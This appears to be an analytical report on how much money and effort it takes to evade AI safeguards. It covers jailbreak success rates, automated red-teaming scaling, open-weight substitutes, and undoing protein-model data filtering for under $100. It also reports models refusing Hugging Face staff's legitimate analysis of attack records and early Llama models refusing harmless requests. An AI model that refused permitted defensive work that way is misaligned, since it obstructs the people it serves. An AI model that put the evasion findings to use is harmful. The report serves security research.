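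The grading may have hidden some successes too. Timm and colleagues checked their three automated graders against people's judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of harmless answers as jailbreaks, but missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If that biology rate applied to every variant, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the most effective attacks may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and Timm and colleagues did find universal biological jailbreaks on an older Grok model. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11 per cent of real jailbreaks.

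### Models from autumn 2026

Public results for newer models use other units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) separates a fixed set of known attacks from adaptive attacks that continue over several messages. In the adaptive test, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is closer to an evasion cost than an average refusal rate is, because an attacker needs only one success. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

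OpenAI built the fixed test from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. Selecting attacks this way may also explain part of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in the cyber jailbreak tests OpenAI described when it announced Astra. The adaptive test is better evidence because its attackers were quite different from those OpenAI used in training. Both tests leave out the filters and other protections around the model, so attackers should need more effort to evade the complete system than these results indicate.

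Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For biological misuse, the chance was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. The rates for chemical misuse were slightly lower. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon.

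These rates are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's results for July, which make the newest models look harder to break. An attack that succeeds in Gray Swan's test may work on only one request, whereas FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on three-quarters of a domain. FAR.AI's measure is more relevant to an attacker who needs dozens of answers, and Gray Swan's to one who needs a single dangerous fact. Converting one result into the other would require knowing how often an attack that works once will work again.

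### From a test result to a real attacker

Both public measures rely on specialists, but many safeguards are meant to stop novices. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than the seven hours its expert took, but doesn't estimate how much longer. A contest Gray Swan held in November 2026 gives some idea of how unevenly people succeed. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 participants, about 26 per cent, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. The share would presumably be lower among ordinary novices, since people who enter such contests are probably more skilled and motivated than most.

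Expert time can also overestimate the effort a novice needs, because a novice can copy a published attack. The jailbreak that took the Institute's expert 10 minutes was a published one. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes FAR.AI's tests in which another published jailbreak let low-skill attackers past the safeguards of an open-weight DeepSeek model. A useful estimate for novices would therefore need separate figures for inventing a jailbreak and for obtaining someone else's.

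A model may also comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer. FAR.AI's graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. Timm and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but cite newer research that found this effect disappears as models become more capable. The Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The chance of a wrong answer therefore offers little reassurance about the strongest models. A novice may still be unable to recognize a correct answer or carry it out, so the cost of getting an answer is only part of the cost of causing harm.

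A safeguard can be much weaker in one domain than in another, so the cost of breaking it in one domain may not apply to others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the technical results are narrower. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal for biological misuse of Grok 4.5. The $58 is therefore the price of breaking the safeguard in some domain, which may not be the one the attacker is interested in.

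Which domain looks weakest depends on how the cost is calculated, so a developer deciding where to strengthen a safeguard could reach opposite conclusions from the same test. FAR.AI's average cost for Grok 4.5 was lowest for cyber misuse, at $24. In its estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyber misuse was the most expensive of the four domains where the search had succeeded, at $206, and chemical misuse was the cheapest, at $102. The most likely explanation is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variations on one another, which the second calculation discounts.

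These results also describe safeguards as they were on particular dates. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June 2026 because the US government imposed controls after the discovery of a narrow jailbreak (one that did not work across a whole domain). According to the security company F5 (2026), access returned on July 1 with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its result applies to the model with that filter. A test in early June might have given a different result, even though the model had the same name.

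## Estimating how fast attackers gain

The faster attackers gain, the sooner a measurement of the effort and money needed to evade a safeguard goes out of date. Evasion takes less of both as attackers become more skilful and their tools fall in price, and attackers are willing to spend more as the model behind the safeguard becomes more valuable to them.

There seems to be no public record of either cost over several years for an unchanged safeguard. Researchers have instead measured related things, such as how often one AI model can get past another's safeguards, what it costs to run a model, and the length of the hacking tasks a model can finish. These measurements show whether attackers are gaining and roughly how fast, but converting them into a change in the margin takes some guesswork.

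### Attackers' skill

Attackers can use AI models to find jailbreaks, so one way to study rising skill is to have models attack each other. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) did this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were open-weight models whose safety training the researchers had removed so they would not refuse to take part. The 29 targets ranged from small open-weight models to leading commercial ones such as OpenAI's o3. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers to try to get targets to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. An attack on a request counted as successful if any try worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

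Each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, served as the measure of its general capability. Average attack success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score. For a fixed target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the capability gap between attacker and target. Attacks usually worked when the attacker was much more capable, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

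The curve has a simple formula. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends, so that going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. With the median values that Panfilov and colleagues found across their targets,

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Suppose a target scores 80 per cent on the exam and its developer never changes the target. The scores in this example are invented, except for the strongest attacker's score of about 62 per cent, which comes from the study.

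| Attacker's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted share of requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 70% | −0.54 | 15% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

The target is the same in every row, but it becomes much less safe as attackers get better models. To keep the share at 9 per cent, the developer would need to replace the target with a model that scores about 91 per cent on the exam by the time attackers reach 80 per cent.

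The curve also seems to apply to models that Panfilov and colleagues did not use to fit it. A version they fitted to one family of open-weight models closely matched the results for the commercial reasoning models. But most of their targets were open-weight models with no separate filters, and getting a model to comply with one harmful request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a complete commercial system would fail.

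A human attacker's ability does not rise with each new model. Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to forecast that a skilled person whose ability stays constant would succeed steadily less often as targets improved. This could mislead a developer that tests only with people, because its testers would find fewer jailbreaks every year while attackers who use AI might be finding more.

An attacker's success was also more closely related to its scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than to those in technical subjects. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuading a model draws on some of the same abilities as persuading a person. If they are right, a developer that tracks only scientific and coding ability could miss some of the abilities that make a new model a good attacker.

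### Whether capable models defend themselves

Releasing more capable models may not be enough for a developer to keep up with attackers, although the formula, which treats attacker and target symmetrically, suggests it could be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' science-test scores explained just under a tenth of the variation in their robustness (an R² of 0.097). But Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 for their own targets.

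The two studies measured different things. AISI averaged the success rates of a selected set of attacks that people had devised. Panfilov and colleagues used AI attackers that adjusted to each target, and took the highest success rate any attacker achieved. Their targets also ranged from very weak models to very strong ones, whereas AISI mostly studies leading models, which probably differ less in capability. A narrower range of capability tends to lower R² even when the underlying relationship is the same.

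Panfilov and colleagues also left four of Meta's early Llama models out of the 0.83 figure. These were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training. Some were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. These exceptions fit AISI's explanation that robustness comes mostly from the effort a company puts into its defences.

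AISI's result is about differences between targets, and it did not compare stronger attackers with weaker ones. It therefore does not contradict the finding that better attackers do better against an unchanged target, which is enough to make an unchanged model less safe as attackers improve. It is doubtful that the next model will be harder to break because it is more capable. AISI points out that it may even be easier to break if the developer has not improved the other defences to match. The rise in expert time from ten minutes to seven hours between two releases shows that developers can gain ground on attackers, but that doing so takes effort.

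### New methods of attack

The exam score doesn't measure the method an attacker uses. When Panfilov and colleagues compared four methods, the stronger ones let the same attackers succeed against more capable targets. They also warn that someone might train a fairly weak model to specialize in attacks, which would make its exam score a poor guide to its attacking skill. So far, models trained to attack a particular target have often done badly against newer targets.

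A better method can suddenly lower the cost of evading a safeguard. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that defeated a filter for a few hundred dollars, although the filter had withstood long human testing. The filter's developer could not have predicted this from attackers' exam scores or from the hours that human testers had already spent without success.

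### What attacks cost

An attacker whose skill and method stay the same can still gain if AI becomes cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

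The fall has been very uneven. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of an OpenAI model that could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for about four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall. The average trend would have produced about a 47-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Thirteenfold a year is a reasonable average, but the cost of a particular kind of attack could fall much faster or slower.

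Only part of an attacker's spending falls at anything like this rate. In an invented example, getting past a safeguard costs $20,000: $12,000 for running AI models and $8,000 for the attacker's time and risk of exposure. If running models becomes 13 times cheaper each year and nothing else changes, the total falls to about $8,900 after one year but only to about $8,100 after two, because nearly all of the remaining cost is time and risk. It will fall much further only if attackers need less time, for instance because AI agents do more of the work.

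Even the $12,000 might fall more slowly than the trend suggests. Attackers pay both to run their own tools and to send requests to the target model. The price of matching an older model's ability falls quickly, but a company can charge what it likes for its newest model. FAR.AI's estimates presumably consist largely of charges for requests to the target, so there is no reason to expect its lower bound of about $14,000 to fall to $1,100 within a year.

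Attackers can also save money by using a model more efficiently. AISI spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model use tools on hacking tasks. With the best version, the model needed to generate about 13 per cent as much text to reach a 25 per cent success rate as it did with an unoptimised version. This nearly eightfold saving is equivalent to more than nine months of falling prices at Epoch AI's rate.

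Developers benefit from lower prices too. A company that spends the same amount on filters every year can run more capable ones, and it can search for jailbreaks automatically on a larger scale. Cheaper AI therefore helps most the side that was shorter of computing power, which was probably the novice with a few thousand dollars rather than the large company. But the company also has to screen every user's requests, while the attacker pays only for their own.

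### The value of hacking help

The best-documented indicator of a model's usefulness for hacking is the length of the tasks it can complete without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

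In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results for software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit, imply a similar rate, doubling every 4.2 months, and a hacking study by the firm Lyptus Research also found an acceleration, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

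| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

A developer who planned around a doubling time of eight months and later learned that it was 4.7 months would have underestimated a year's growth by about half. Two models then exceeded the faster trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. By May 2026, about eight months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed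 a limit on how much text it could process. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump. Its tests had also become too easy to measure the two models' limits.

The limit on text adds another uncertainty. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. In simulated attacks on whole networks it allows up to 100 million, and it thinks the models would improve further with more. Attackers don't have to observe either limit. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, in about 17 months 100 million tokens from an equally capable model will cost what 2.5 million cost now. Cheaper AI therefore makes the help that a safeguard blocks more valuable, as well as lowering the cost of evading the safeguard.

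None of this measures how fast the tolerated cost grows. A model that can work alone for eight hours is worth more to a criminal than one that can work alone for 16 minutes, but not necessarily 30 times more. The hacking tasks are self-contained and no one defends the simulated networks, so a model that succeeds in the tests may not earn an attacker much against a well-protected company.

### The value of biological help

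A model's value to someone who wants a biological weapon is harder to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial estimated the help those filters are meant to block.

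The trial found no significant effect. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40 per cent of the group with AI and 19 per cent of the group without it to finish. The result is weak evidence that AI was useless, because with so few finishers the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

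After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range matters most for judging a safeguard, because it means mid-2025 models are unlikely to provide a very large benefit, at least to novices working alone.

Computer-based tests have found larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.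 AISI also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol.

An obvious explanation for the difference is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both halves of Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also contributed. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

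Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. If so, current models are more useful than the trial's results suggest. The researchers tested the newer models' advice without repeating the laboratory work, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A developer can use the trial as a starting point for estimating uplift in biology, but not to estimate how fast that uplift is growing.

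Measuring how fast the benefit to novices is growing would require repeated trials, which are slow. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers recalls that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The organiser proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker computer-based tests that companies can run on each model. Two or three repeats with the same tasks would show whether the benefit to novices is growing at a similar rate to the hacking results.

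More successful laboratory work would not raise the danger to the public by the same proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Someone who can do the laboratory work still has to obtain materials, avoid getting caught and want to cause an outbreak.

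How much an attacker will put up with to get past a safeguard depends on how useful they expect the model to be, which may differ from how useful it is. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Would-be attackers who have never got past a safeguard may likewise overestimate the model behind it. News of a powerful model could then immediately make them willing to put up with more, even if the model turned out to be of little practical use to novices.

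### Steady drift and sudden jumps

Attackers gain both gradually and in sudden jumps. Falling prices and improvements in general capability mostly help them gradually, and a developer can extrapolate these trends with some confidence for a few months. The automated method of February 2026 was a jump, and the hacking results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have been jumps too. An update to an existing model can also produce a jump. AISI received an updated version of Mythos Preview that completed, in three of ten attempts, a simulated network attack no model had completed before.

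Two safeguards can decline at the same average rate but give very different amounts of warning. In an invented example, both cost $20,000 to evade today and $2,500 in three years. The cost of evading the first halves every year. The cost of evading the second stays at $20,000 for two and a half years, then drops to $2,500 when someone finds a new method. If the developers test every six months, the first test would show that the cost of evading the first safeguard had fallen to about $14,100, so its developer would know that it was weakening. The developer of the second would see no decline in five tests in a row if the fifth came just before the discovery.

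Fitting a smooth curve to data that contain a jump can overstate or understate future gains. If AISI included Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its trend, the estimated doubling time would be shorter. That estimate would be correct if progress has accelerated, but too short if the two models were a one-off. If progress has accelerated, leaving them out would make the estimate too long. A few more models released at ordinary intervals would probably show which is the case, but a developer has to judge its safeguard before then.

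Drift and jumps also differ in which attackers they help. A fall in the price of running AI helps nearly everyone at once, including novices, whereas a new method of attack helps only a few people until it spreads. A new method can therefore make evasion much easier for the most capable attackers while barely changing it for everyone else, and a developer that tests only with published methods would not detect the change.

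Jumps are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well. If a developer has seen two in the past year, and they occur independently at a constant average rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every four years to seven a year. Their size is just as uncertain, because one new method might cut the evasion cost by a third and another by 99 per cent. But past jumps show that a safeguard can lose most of its margin between two tests, even when every measured trend is slow.

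## When attackers can use another model

An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon rarely needs one particular company's model. If a less protected model is about as good, the attacker can switch to it, and the first company's safeguard no longer matters to that attacker even though nobody has broken it. The substitute could be another company's hosted model or an open-weight model that the attacker runs privately. Some hosted models are far easier to jailbreak than others. For some specialised tools, an attacker could also build a copy.

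Attackers therefore have to pay only the lowest cost across all the routes to the help they want:

cost to the attacker = min(cost of route 1, cost of route 2, ...).

In the earlier invented example, the safeguard costs $20,000 to evade and the attacker would give up at $8,000, a margin of 2.5. If someone then releases an equally capable open-weight model, and removing its safeguards and running it costs $1,000, the margin across all routes falls to 0.125. Doubling the cost of evading the company's own safeguard to $40,000 would not change that margin.

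An attacker deterred by one AI model's safeguards can switch to another model and harm the same people, whereas a car alarm that sends a thief elsewhere still protects the car's owner.

Substitutes are usually less capable than the best closed models, so a safeguard keeps some of its value. In the earlier invented example of uplift, the work took two months with the company's model, and evading its safeguard took another four. Thirty attackers would spend at least two months, 20 of them at least three, and five at least six.

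| Available substitute | Succeed if the company has no safeguard | Succeed with the safeguard | Stopped by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Open-weight model that takes three months | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Open-weight model that takes two months | 30 | 30 | 0 |

With the three-month substitute, the safeguard still stops ten people. But it would stop the same ten if it took only a little over a month to evade, because attackers would rather use the open-weight model than evade a stronger safeguard.

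The substitute also makes it easier for the company to call its safeguard sufficient, because the company's safeguarded model adds no uplift once the three-month substitute is available. But the number of people who succeed rises from five to 20.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two months to seven, partly because they measure different things.

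*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, matches open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

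In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag is shorter for general ability, where Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also looked at general ability, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. For the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days by December 3. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Attackers therefore waited 64 days for that level of ability, which was 93 days old by December 3.

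| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking; time between the releases of similar models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking; how long ago closed models had the same index score | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability; days since a closed model reached the same score | 93 days (64 at release) |

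A developer that used the general figure to plan for hacking could expect substitute models sooner than they will arrive. By Raschka's count, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the model "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. None of these figures covers biology.

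The lag can also change suddenly. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. Still, the five months between the two announcements fit the independent estimates fairly well.

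Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. Safeguards barely hindered the tests.

But some attackers will not be able to run a model on the day its weights come out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when to release model weights, notes that Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. An attacker without that hardware could pay a hosting company, which might notice the misuse.

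### Rebuilding a restricted tool

On October 26, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced two studies of safeguards for biological AI tools, which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but keep the tool private, partly to prevent misuse. This protection fails if an attacker can give the paper to a coding agent and get back a working copy.

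*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three tools and four agents. Each agent received the training data and either the tool's paper or just its abstract, and had 12 hours on one graphics chip without internet access. The researchers then compared each copy with the original tool on one of its functions.

| Tool | Result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed tool for designing molecules (the simplest) | All four agents roughly matched the original | $12.73 |
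| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | With the full paper, each agent's best copy scored between 82 and 113 per cent of the original | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures (the most complex) | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

These costs are tiny compared with the work such projects used to take. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that rebuilding AlphaFold2, a tool for predicting protein structures, took dozens of academics. They also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused. This would have done little to stop an attacker, because four other models did not refuse.

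The scores make the results look more alarming than they are. A copy can beat the original on one measure without being a better tool, and the closed tool was measured by the share of its molecules that were chemically valid, which was easy to score well on. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored well on RFdiffusion3, but only because it looked up known structures instead of building a working generator. Only one of the three tools was really closed, and the agents may have remembered parts of the other two. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts to copy ProteinMPNN.

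Most importantly, the researchers supplied the training data. Giving agents the full paper raised their average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent but made no clear difference on the other two tools. A developer therefore gains little by publishing less detail. Keeping the data private might protect a tool better, but the researchers did not test that.

### Filtering an open model's training data

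Developers release many biological models as open weights, which rules out monitoring and account bans. Some developers instead remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well this works and how long it lasts. They trained models of five sizes on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins.

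Filtering worked at first. Models trained without viral proteins were worse than unfiltered models at tasks involving those proteins, and about as good at most other tasks. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

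Further training on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost ability, using $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model. Almost any attacker would pay that, so filtering alone leaves a margin far below one against someone who has the data and knows how to train a model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of ordinary language models, found that filtered models could withstand up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous material, while other methods had generally failed within a few dozen. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that those 10,000 steps would cost less than $100. The two studies largely agree, and *Deep Ignorance* sounds much more encouraging because it measures resistance in training steps instead of dollars.

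The cost of undoing the filter rose with model size. If it kept rising roughly in proportion, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. That is a real obstacle for a casual user but within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues assumed for a novice. The extrapolation is very rough, because the researchers trained each model only once and the largest had just three billion parameters.

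The dollar figures exclude the work of finding suitable data and the skill needed to use it. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, and coding agents may increasingly supply the skill. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people modify biological tools as well as build them. If so, the two October studies describe parts of the same problem, and restricting the most dangerous data would help with both. Neither study measured anyone's ability to cause harm, and predicting how viral proteins behave is still far from making a weapon.

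### What defenders do with the time

If open-weight models catch up within months, restricting a closed model can only delay attackers. The adaptation-buffer argument is that the value of this delay depends on how well defenders use it. AISI makes a version of this argument, calling the lag "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models.

Defenders may have more or less time to prepare than the lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. They gain time if the developer warns them about a capability before releasing the closed model, or if the open-weight model needs expensive hardware. They lose time if attackers find an easy way past the closed model's safeguards.

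Mythos Preview is probably the best example of a developer using the buffer deliberately. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a vulnerability protects users only after the software's developer fixes it and they install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. The number of fixes users had installed before GLM-5.3 came out would therefore be a better measure of what the restriction achieved than the number of vulnerabilities found.

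In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the restriction was pointless because it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That was largely right as a forecast, but about three months passed before Anthropic concluded that a comparable open-weight model had arrived. Three months is enough time to fix a lot of software, but it is much less useful in biology, where developing a vaccine or changing how hospitals prepare for an outbreak can take years.

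Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. Suppose that attackers take an average time a to get a substitute and defenders take an average time d to put protection in place, with each side equally likely to finish at any moment if it has not already done so. If the developer never releases the model publicly, the formula simplifies to

chance that defenders finish first = a / (a + d).

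The times below are invented, though the attackers' times cover roughly the range of the published lags.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers average 2 months | Attackers average 4 months | Attackers average 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| 3 months | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| 12 months | 14% | 25% | 37% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the defenders' time helps as much as doubling the attackers'. A company that can no longer strengthen its safeguard cheaply might therefore do more good by helping defenders install fixes sooner.

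Restricting a model for longer does not make up for slow defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers need three months on average and defenders two years. A one-year head start gives the defenders an 11.0 per cent chance of finishing first, and an unlimited one raises that to only 11.1 per cent.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model covers three groups: sophisticated attackers who look for substitutes, opportunists who misuse a model only if it is easy to get, and defenders. Sophisticated attackers can try several routes at once, such as stealing a model, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign release. If three independent routes would each take three years on average, the first success comes after an average of one year. Closing one route extends that average to 18 months. Stopping one kind of leak can therefore delay these attackers even when other routes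 remain open, provided those routes are not much faster. Restricting a model also delays any defenders who don't get early access.

With Commey's illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years to find a substitute. Defenders take about 1.43 years, perhaps because defenders have less money or obey the law. After a year, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model would then help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help opportunists most, because hardly any of them would have found a substitute on their own. Showing that withholding a model delays defenders is therefore not enough to justify releasing it.

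Safeguards can delay defenders too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2 on their own computers. Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed them, so this case doesn't establish how serious the problem is. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a private model ready for emergencies.

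Commey also argues that safeguards on open-weight models are worthwhile, even though a skilled attacker can remove them, when the opportunistic misuse they prevent matters more than the legitimate work they obstruct. In the main example, safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective, and releasing the model with them is much better than releasing it without them.

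The 62 per cent is an assumption, however, so the model is not evidence that removable safeguards deter opportunists. There is some reason to think they do, since about three-quarters of entrants to Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest failed to break any model, but those entrants could not alter the models they attacked. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, and an opportunist then only has to download it. The safeguards on GLM-5.3 were also so weak in Anthropic's tests that they may deter very few people.

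Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, and giving selected defenders a head start before public release was best in 31.3 per cent. Permanently controlled access was best in 18.3 per cent, and releasing weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they are not probabilities. A wider range of assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3 per cent, and a narrower range cut it to 7.7 per cent.

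For biological weapons, the most important number is the expected loss from releasing weights that can never be recalled, and a developer has to estimate it itself. If one misuse could kill millions of people, that loss could outweigh all the benefits of release that the model includes, even if a restriction delayed attackers by only a few months.

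## Choosing a safety margin and an expiry date

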